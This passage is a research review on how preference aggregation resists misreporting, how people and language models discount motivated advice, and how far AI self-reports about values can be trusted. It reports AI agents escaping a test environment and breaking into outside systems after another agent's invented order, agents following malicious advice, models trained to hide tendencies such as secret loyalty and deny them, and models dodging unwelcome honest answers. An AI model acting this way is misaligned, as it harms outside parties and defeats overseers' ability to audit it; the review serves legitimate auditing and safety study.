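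The loss in accuracy has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second. With 100 raters ($k$) and 10 features ($d$), each rater would have to make far more than 100,000 comparisons ($n$) to keep the second part small, if we ignore constants. The method may do better in practice than this guarantee, but the case for it rests on proofs.

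The first part also depends on the median weight approaching the average as more raters join. The proof includes this claim for a broad class of distributions, but it is false for lopsided ones. If 70% of raters give a feature a weight of +1 and 30% give it −4, the average is −0.5, but the median stays at +1 however many raters there are. The method would then keep choosing behaviour that does more harm than good by the raters' own values.

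### One vote per question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that count only which side each person takes on each question, so exaggerating how much you care has no effect. In one such rule, a random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random for each question and gives that person's preferred answer. They prove that these rules are strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. They also prove that a single model can reproduce a random dictatorship's average effects, exactly or as closely as desired, by giving different answers with the right frequencies.

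They also prove that ordinary RLHF with pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule of this kind when raters always pick the answer they prefer. This is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' result because the methods differ. The program in the chatbot example estimated each rater's weights and added them up, so strong feelings counted for more. In the pooled version, each comparison counts as one vote, and the model answers at random in proportion to the votes.

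The result holds only approximately when raters are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers one answer might honestly pick it 60% of the time, and can pull the model further toward it by picking it every time. The result also depends on the model dividing its responses among the possible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that RLHF can amount to a Borda count, which ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, and that this rewards misreporting.

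Suppose three raters compare four answers in pairs, and the system gives only the answer with the most wins. Two raters rank them A, B, C, D and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A gets 8 wins and B gets 7. If the third rater claims to rank them B, C, D, A, then A drops to 6 and the system gives B, which still has 7.

A random dictatorship can also lead to much lower total welfare than the best possible choice. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few are badly harmed by it, the rule still mostly gives the majority's answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit. They then fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 raters. On all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible total, because the extreme pattern in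 the proof didn't occur. This is evidence about how much welfare would be lost by using a rule that keeps raters honest, but it doesn't test whether raters would lie under other rules.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group of raters can gain by misreporting. In its model, each group wants only to make its favourite answer more likely, and does best by reporting that answer truthfully.

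### Paying and checking raters

Several groups have adapted payments like those of the pivotal mechanism to RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Charging a rater for influence would also be strange when the developer is paying that rater to work.

Developers can more easily reward accuracy on questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a bonus for raters who do well on hidden test questions, and recommends using questions that have clear answers and look like the rest. In its experiments, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks. But most comparisons have no correct answer, because raters may legitimately prefer different things, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. A rater with an agenda can answer every clear question correctly and misreport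 only on the contested ones, like the enemy in Sobel's model who tells the truth about small matters.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers raters who want influence for its own sake, and whose answers the platform can check later, for example with road sensors that show whether a route was congested. Even with such checks, a badly designed rule for weighting raters can reward exaggeration. Suppose raters report the probability of congestion, and the outcome counts as 100% if the route was congested and 0% if it wasn't. A rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 20 percentage points of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 50 points, and otherwise 0. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, and 0.6 for reporting 80%.

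Hao and Duan instead reduce each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. The same rater then expects an error of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.28 from saying 80%, so they keep more weight on average by reporting honestly. In their experiments, the probability of selecting the most accurate rater started equal to that of the others and rose to over 0.9 when every rater gave feedback, and to nearly 0.8 when only one gave feedback at a time. But a rater who wants the model to favour a particular company may be willing to give up some weight to push it in that direction.

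All these rules depend on raters having preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Paying such raters to be truthful may get them to think harder, but it can't reveal opinions they don't have.

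## How well people and language models allow for motives

The vigilance model describes how an ideal listener would discount a recommendation from someone who gains by making it. Psychologists have compared people with this ideal listener, and more recently researchers have done the same with language models, which now read a lot of advertising and advice on people's behalf.

### Credit cards, houses and prescriptions

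Oktar and colleagues first tested their model in 2024 on 77 adults in the United States. Participants rated a recommended credit card for every combination of speaker, from a stranger to a romantic partner, and referral bonus, from \$0 to \$1,000.

Participants thought better of the card when the person recommending it seemed to care about them, and worse of it as the bonus grew. The bonus lowered their opinion less when the person seemed to care more. This interaction is the most informative result, because a listener who marked down all paid advice by the same amount wouldn't show it. It was also the weakest of the three effects, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.09, which barely excluded zero. Oktar and colleagues had not yet fitted the model to the ratings, so the study showed only that people's judgements moved in the predicted directions.

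*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two studies in which the researchers fitted the model and preregistered their main analyses, committing to them before collecting data. In the first, each of 626 participants judged a credit card, a house or a prescription. The incentive was a referral bonus for the card, a commission for the house and a drug company's payment for the prescription. Every participant rated all 16 combinations of four speakers and four incentives.

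Again, larger incentives lowered trust, but less so when the speaker seemed benevolent. The average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions.

A much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence without considering why the speaker said anything, did just as well as the vigilance model. The rule explained 31.9% of the variation in individual ratings and the vigilance model 31.7%. The rule also scored better on a standard measure that penalises adjustable parameters, since it has none and the vigilance model has three. The vigilance model was better only at predicting how much each rise in the incentive lowered trust, because the simple rule predicts the same drop for a stranger and a partner.

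The second study, with 555 participants, tested a case where the vigilance model and the subtraction rule make different predictions. Its speakers and listeners shared the payoffs, and larger incentives raised trust, whereas the subtraction rule predicts that they will always lower it. The vigilance model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the rule's correlations were all negative, from −0.21 to −0.59.

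A rule that *added* the incentive would have done well in the second study, as the researchers point out, but it would have failed in the first. People might still switch between the two rules depending on whether the payoffs are shared. These studies can't rule that out, because people who switched would behave much like the vigilance model.

The second study also gave participants a lot of help. They read that the payoffs were shared, answered a question about this, learned whether they were right and then read another explanation. The researchers excluded 83 people who still didn't understand, and over 100 more for other reasons. So the study shows that people use a shared interest correctly once someone has pointed it out, but not whether they would notice it on their own. A clinic manager would have to do that when a colleague recommends a booking system they will both use.

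### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their level or scale. A listener's judgments can therefore correlate perfectly with the rational model's even if the listener believes far too much of what people say.

Suppose four colleagues each recommend a different booking system, and the systems' correct probabilities of being good are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Two managers each make their own estimates and would buy any system they think is at least 70% likely to be good.

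| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80%, 84%, 88%, 92% | 55%, 55%, 75%, 75% |
| Correlation with the correct figures | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average error | 21 points | 5 points |
| Systems they would buy | All four | The two that are good enough |

Manager A has the better correlation and makes the worse decisions.

The advice studies couldn't have detected Manager A's mistake. The credit card was imaginary, so no rating of it was right or wrong. The model also took participants' own opinions of the speakers as inputs. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that people combine benevolence and incentives sensibly, but not that they trust the right speakers or trust them the right amount. The punishment studies have the same limit, because the acts were imaginary and had no true degree of wrongness.

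Averaging also makes people look more consistent than they are. For individual participants, the average correlation with the model was 0.60 in the first study and 0.41 in the second.

### True statements that mislead

Measuring accuracy requires a task with a right answer. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) used one in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender sees a hidden number and several noisy clues to it, but can show a receiver only some of the clues and cannot lie. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess of the number, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. Both know how many clues the sender had to choose from.

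A favourable clue is much weaker evidence if someone picked it from many. Suppose the clinic manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the appointment system is good. Each patient's comment is favourable with probability 0.8 if the system is good and 0.3 if it isn't. A colleague shows the manager one favourable comment. If the colleague had only that comment, the chance that the system is good rises to 73%. If they picked the best of three, it rises to 60%, and if they picked the best of ten, it rises to only 51%, because even a bad system would almost always get at least one favourable comment in ten.

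Farina and colleagues let senders show receivers at most one clue or at most three, chosen from a set of exactly that many, ten or fifty. Receivers rightly became more sceptical as the set grew, but their guesses were too high in every version of the game. They did fairly well when the sender had not selected the clues, and made larger errors when the sender had picked the best ones or held some back. A correlation would reflect the growing scepticism but not the fact that receivers were still too trusting.

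Some senders misled the receiver less than the theory predicts. Most showed their best clues whatever the hidden number was, but a minority did so only when the number was high. When it was low, they held back favourable clues that would have misled the receiver. These clues were all genuine, whereas the honesty penalty in the adapted speaker model applies only to false statements. For some people, the penalty should also cover true but misleading statements.

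Fang and colleagues explain how a listener can guard against true but selective statements. In their example, an investigator with drug company funding truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A vigilant listener considers what else the investigator could have said. If most patients had improved, someone who wanted to sell the drug would have said "most", so "some" suggests that the true share is small. Fang and colleagues showed that this reasoning works in simulated listeners, but not that people use it.

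In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) tested people on a related problem. Participants guessed the size and position of a rectangle using clues from a helpful provider, one who picked clues at random, or one of two who could mislead but not lie. A helpful provider might mark two opposite corners. A misleading one might mark two points close together near the middle, so that a trusting learner pictures a small rectangle.

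People learned efficiently from a helpful provider, much as a Bayesian model predicted, even when they had not been told that the provider was helpful. They usually recognised an unhelpful provider too, but struggled to work out what a misleading provider was doing and how to respond. Alister and colleagues conclude that participants assumed the provider meant to help unless they received explicit feedback, and did not adjust fully even then.

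A learner who knows that the provider wants to mislead therefore still needs to know how, because two points near the middle suggest a large rectangle only if the provider is trying to make it look small. In the terms of the procedure for the manager, these participants had a reasonable posterior over motives but a poor speaker model. Having been a provider didn't help them, and in one experiment it made people worse at learning from random clues.

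### Distrust and stubbornness

People can also give other people's statements too little weight. In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (2024), two players answered the same questions, one after the other. After answering once, the second player saw either the first player's advice or their actual answer. Watson and Morgan call seeing the actual answer "spying". The players' rewards were cooperative, competitive or neutral.

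When the players were competing, the first player's advice was least honest and the second player took the least notice of it. Given the choice, second players preferred to spy on the first player. These are sensible reactions to motive, since a player who doesn't know they're being watched has no reason to fake an answer.

But suspicion explains only part of why people ignored each other. According to Wu and colleagues, who later adapted the task, second players moved on average 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards a spied answer. The first player had the easier version of each question, so moving about a third of the way was probably too little. Distrust can't explain why second players moved so little towards spied answers. Similarly, a manager who seems suspicious of a colleague's claim may just prefer their own first impression.

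Watson and Morgan also found, to their surprise, that when second players could choose which kind of information to see, advice influenced them more than spying did, whatever the payoffs. The people who chose advice may have been more trusting than the rest.

### Language models as listeners

In the first of three experiments on language models, Wu and colleagues used Watson and Morgan's task, in which players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, both models moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and further when the rewards were cooperative. But the models were easier to influence when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, moving more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

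In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues repeated the advice studies with ten language models. They compared how each language model rated the recommended options with the vigilance model's predictions, which were based on that same language model's ratings of the speakers and incentives.

| Language model | Correlation with the vigilance model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
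| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The small models did badly, and so did DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length before answering. Its score depended heavily on its role. The correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user had received the recommendation and wanted help with it. Most people would use the model in the second role, where its answers took no account of the speaker or the incentive.

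In the third experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read transcripts of 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. They rated the product, the trustworthiness of the channel and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations with the vigilance model fell sharply, to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the other material in the transcripts was distracting the models, and this is supported by the correlations being generally higher for short transcripts than for long ones. They then added an instruction to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly in eight. The largest gain was GPT-4o's, from about zero to 0.31.

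These figures could be low even if the models weren't gullible. Every promotion was paid for, so incentives probably varied less than in the card scenario, where bonuses ran from nothing to \$1,000. Less variation lowers a correlation even if the reasoning behind it stays the same. The transcripts also contain facts about the product, which a good listener would use but the vigilance model leaves out. The improvement with the extra sentence shows that the models gave more weight to motives, but nobody checked whether their product ratings became more accurate.

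All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The newer models aren't necessarily better at allowing for motives, since some of the most capable reasoners in the table did it poorly.

### Agents that take bad advice

The 2026 evidence comes mostly from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) begins with an incident from July 2026, in which internal OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board. One had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to outside systems. When another then posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, the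 first took this as authorisation and ran the code. It doesn't seem to have considered who gave the order or why.

Robinson and colleagues tested six newer models as agents: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best of four online listings when one was a scam, or choose which of four code changes would repair a security flaw. An adviser, played by GPT-5, knew the right choice and sent the agent suggestions. A benevolent adviser pointed to the best choice, and a malicious one steered the agent away from it or towards the worst. The agent knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

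Without an adviser, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Benevolent advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. Results varied a lot from task to task. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points on the websites but only 10 on the code.

The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked to. They rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and benevolent ones 0.54, on a scale from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (best possible). Robinson and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust, since the agents could judge the suggestions but didn't do so unprompted. They suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it rewards models for going along with what people say, but they didn't test this.

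They tried two remedies. The first was to warn the agent in its instructions that the advice might be helpful or manipulative, and to tell it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was right. The second was a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that keeps the adviser's words from the agent. One copy of the model extracts the suggested action, another scores that action without seeing the advice, and a third decides what it would do without any advice. The success rates below are calculated from their reported averages.

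| | No remedy | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious adviser | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Benevolent adviser | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The harness protects agents well against a malicious adviser, with whom they solve nearly as many tasks as they do with no adviser. But it also limits how much they gain from a benevolent adviser, with whom they solve only slightly more tasks than with none.

The way the harness works explains this. It keeps an estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the adviser is, and updates it from the score $v$ of each suggested action:

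$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P - \lambda), \qquad P = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}$$

$P$ is the result of Bayes' rule. The harness moves only part of the way towards $P$ because of $\alpha$, which Robinson and colleagues set to 0.5. When the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

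Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.5. The agent can follow the first suggestion only if its score is above 0.89, so it will ignore most good advice early on. If every suggestion scores 0.54, the average for benevolent advice, the agent first follows the adviser at the fourth suggestion. The harness therefore suits long dealings with one adviser better than single decisions.

Over long dealings, the harness is vulnerable to the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until the stakes are high and then lies. After five suggestions that score 0.54, $\lambda$ is 0.79. If the sixth scores −0.47, $\lambda$ falls only to 0.74, and the harness follows the advice even though it has just judged the action harmful, because the score affects the decision only through the adviser's reputation. A safer design would also let a very bad score block the action directly.

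Whether the harness is worth using depends on how common malicious advisers are. On the averages above, agents with no remedy solve the most tasks if fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, agents with the harness do if the share is between about 32% and 39%, and agents that ignore all advice do if it is higher. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but one of the viruses that Robinson and colleagues collected wiped the whole operating system of their test machine. When failures can be that severe, protection is worth having even if malicious advisers are rare.

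### The motives that models attribute

A listener's conclusions also depend on its prior beliefs about the speaker's motives. Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models start with more charitable beliefs than people do, at least about those who report wrongdoing.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Dr Bauer either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Dreher had five language models answer as simulated people with ages and backgrounds similar to those of the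 human participants.

The models' average ratings of moral character in the four versions of the story correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95, but their ratings of motives differed from people's. People thought Dr Bauer was no more concerned for others after reporting than after staying silent, and they rated a wish to harm the colleague as more likely after reporting, by 0.66 points on a six-point scale. Every model rated Dr Bauer as more concerned for others after reporting, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The models' ratings of the wish to harm changed only slightly, some rising and some falling.

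The study also shows that a high correlation can hide a failure. Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but the model rated staying silent (4.09) almost the same as going to the newspaper (4.08).

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four newer models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and malice lower. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller open model, was not charitable in every case. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, its ratings were lower than people's on duty and concern for others as well.

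Wu and Shi then tested whether Gemma internally represented suspicions that its ratings didn't reflect. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity to detect a concept. They trained one probe for each motive on short texts that state why someone acted. They compared the probe's reading with the rating Gemma was about to give, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one. These are the results when Dr Bauer reports to the clinic.

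| Motive | Internal reading | Rating given |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two columns do not differ significantly, so there is no sign that Gemma's ratings understated suspicion present in its internal activity. For duty and concern for others, the ratings far exceeded what the probes detected. But a probe detects only one kind of internal signal, so a low reading doesn't rule out other traces of the motive in the model. Probing also requires access to a model's internal activity, so Wu and Shi could not use it on the Claude models.

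Gemma often attributed behaviour to malice when the story supplied a reason for it. Wu and Shi gave it a parallel story about an insurance employee and had it complete a sentence about why he acted that way. People who explained his behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma did so in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

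People's answers in these studies can't be used to judge whether the models are accurate, because Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive. The people may be too cynical, or the models too charitable. But a listener's prior strongly affects what they conclude. In the main example, the manager gave self-interest a 30% prior. After hearing "high", the manager was 72% sure of a high value and saw a 45% chance of self-interest. A more charitable listener with a 5% prior would be 86% sure of a high value and see only a 9% chance of self-interest.

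Gemma's response to the grudge and the effect of the extra sentence in the YouTube experiment both suggest that models allow for motives more when the text mentions them. So a manager who asks a language model to assess the project leads' budget requests has good reason to state that the money comes with two extra staff. Stating this is probably safer than a general warning to be suspicious, which made Robinson and colleagues' agents turn down good advice as well as bad.

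## Interpreting an AI system's statements about its own values

Suppose the clinic manager is thinking of letting a language model answer patients' messages, and asks the model what it cares about. The model says "I value honesty". Developers train models on examples of how a good assistant talks, so a model may say this 99% of the time whatever drives the rest of its behaviour. The likelihood ratio is then

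$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{not honest})} = \frac{0.99}{0.99} = 1$$

so the statement carries no information, however often the model repeats it.

A colleague who always says "high" because it makes them money gives us no information by saying it. A model's statement about its own values can be just as uninformative even if the model has nothing to gain, because training can produce the same statement in honest and dishonest models.

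An AI system's unusual answer about its values may be informative even when its usual answer is not. If honest models said "I value honesty" 99.9% of the time and dishonest ones 99%, that answer would be almost no evidence of honesty, but any other answer would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 10. Such answers would be rare, and a developer who saw one would probably train the model not to give it.

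### Why a report can differ from the objective

A model may have learned a phrase unconnected to how it acts, much as small children learn to say "sorry."

A model may also describe itself as well as it can and still be wrong. Training that rewards good answers to patients puts little pressure on a model to learn how it arrives at those answers.

A model may also represent its aims accurately but report something else because of how the listener would respond. If developers retrain any model that admits to flattering users, a model that aims to keep flattering them has a reason to deny it. The vigilance model applies in its original form only in this case, where the speaker chooses words for their effect.

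The manager can look for signs of each cause by asking the model to predict its own behaviour in cases such as a patient misreading a test result. A model that only recites "I value honesty" may correctly predict that it would give the patient false comfort. A model that lacks self-knowledge will overestimate its honesty in some cases and underestimate it in others. A model that reports for effect will mostly err in the direction that suits it, especially when it has read that developers will act on the answer.

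### Reports compared with decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make decisions about simplified medical cases, such as possible heart disease or a crying infant. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers separately asked each model for the probability of illness, then used the noisy choice rule to find the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They also asked each model to state these penalties.

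If deferring isn't an option, someone who thinks a missed illness is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above $1/(1+k)$. A model whose stated $k$ is 9 should therefore diagnose at any probability above 10%. If it diagnoses only above 25%, it is acting as if $k$ were 3.

All four models tended to overstate how much more weight their decisions gave to avoiding a missed illness. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched each set of weights.

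| Model | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for a particular case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The researchers chose the fitted costs to explain these decisions, which gives those costs a built-in advantage. For Llama, they explained the decisions only slightly better than its own statements about particular cases did. The models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about false alarms, so learned phrasing or poor self-knowledge seems a more likely explanation than deliberate deception.

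This study uses the model's decisions as ground truth, but interpreting them requires the model's reported probabilities, which are also self-reports. Random noise of about 10% in these probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%, but a consistent bias could change them more.

How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 models' abstract preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with their choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the value rankings from the two tests correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the researchers then counted only its clear preferences. When models could also decline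 to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no settled preference, rather than that it misreports one.

*Alignment Revisited* asked models about a moral principle and then had them imagine controlling a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such dilemmas are imaginary. Both answers are statements, so a mismatch between them shows that a model's statements are inconsistent, not that it acts against what it says.

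Wang and colleagues instead gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the tasks were questions to answer, and models strongly avoided those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that, given such a question and an otherwise similar one, a model would pick the unwelcome one only about 14% of the time. This only partly contradicts a model's statement "I value honesty", because a model that answers a different question has not told anyone anything false.

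*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' behavior in 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly taken from economics, with their behavior in three games about shared resources. All three models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, but almost none in the games, where they usually gave less weight to the environment as well. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

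But the games may not show what the models "really" value either. A model may treat a game as a task where the goal is to score well, just as people may bankrupt their friends at Monopoly because the goal is to win, which doesn't show how much they care about them.

### Reported motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the question was repeated, with an average correlation of 0.88. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks at a time. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average.

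Reported motivation also correlated with how well the models did the tasks (0.33 to 0.41) and how much effort they seemed to make (0.31 to 0.44), as judged by a language model. The higher figure in each range comes from reports made after the task, when the models could see their own answers and might have been judging those instead of their motivation.

A serious weakness of these correlations is that they compare different tasks. The tasks included counting to a billion, which any model would rate as tedious and do badly. A model could learn from human writing which tasks sound enjoyable and report accordingly, without the report having any effect on its work. The models even reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. People who rated the same task expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to do it.

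Changing the prompt is a better test because the task stays the same. Promising a \$1,000 reward raised reported motivation, but encouraging prompts like this one had mixed effects on the quality of the work. Discouraging prompts reduced both effort and quality. However, one of them told the model there was "no point in trying hard", so the model may just have been following instructions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its work. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to fit a ranking for each model that predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won.

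A panel of language models compared the results without seeing which outcome had been promised. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time against work done for a low-ranked one (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). Promising a preferred outcome produced no better work than promising nothing. The models doing the work could have done better, since their work won 76.8% of the time when they were told directly to make an effort.

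This is stronger evidence about incentives than the correlations across tasks. It doesn't show that outcomes never matter to a model's work, because models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor. The models may have learned in training to avoid helping harmful causes without learning to try harder for good ones. They may also not have believed the sponsor was real.

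### Candour and kindness

Researchers can also infer a language model's priorities from what it says about things other than its own values. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted Yoon and colleagues' model of polite speech to language models' comments on poems, cakes and presentations. Each language model read how many stars the speaker would privately give the work, then chose among eight comments. The fitted weights measured how much the choice was influenced by the goals of informing, pleasing, and making the speaker look informative or kind.

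This method's results can be checked against a known answer only when researchers set the speaker's goal. Telling the language models to be informative or kind shifted the fitted weights in sensible directions, and more sharply than the same goals did in people. When the models were told to make someone feel good, the weights on informing and pleasing were both low, and the weight on self-presentation was high. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, but they had not yet tested it on models trained to be sycophantic.

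They also trained two open models on two sets of feedback, using two training methods. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informing, and feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to a higher weight on pleasing. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback.

Because the comments are not about the model itself, a stock phrase such as "I value honesty" can't distort them. But some versions of the question asked what a named person would say, so the answers may partly reflect what the models know about human manners. The fit was also only moderate, with an average squared error of 0.03 on data left out of the fitting, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

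### Models with known objectives

The most direct check on a self-report is to train a model to have a particular tendency and then ask the model about it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 tendencies, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the tendency and others on documents that described it.

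Many of these models readily admitted the tendency when asked. For the models trained on conversations, this is evidence of self-knowledge, because their training showed them how to behave without describing the behavior. An admission from a model trained on documents is weaker evidence, since the model may just be repeating the documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. Admissions became much rarer, but the behaviour remained. Training can therefore leave a tendency in place while making a model's report equally likely whether or not it has that tendency, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

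This produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses about the hidden tendency. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another AI system write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Another tool had the model write the *user's* next message, a technique Marks and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on hidden objectives. With a second AI system again supplying the prompts, the success rate was 53.2%.

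Both tools collect statements from outside the assistant's role, where the training against confession may have less effect. They helped mainly with models trained on documents, which might reproduce those documents when continuing a text. Most of the benefit disappeared for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. An attempt to make the models more honest by altering their internal activity lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

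Developers can also train models to admit more. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal a hidden objective in sabotage tasks, even when pressured to conceal it. The researchers could check these admissions because they knew both the errors and the objectives.

Another approach ignores self-reports and infers the reward function from a model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. They trained models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover this reward from pairs of outputs, one from before training and one from after.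 For the likelihood, they used the noisy choice rule, treating the trained model's output as the chosen option and modeling each text's reward as a weighted sum of numerical features.

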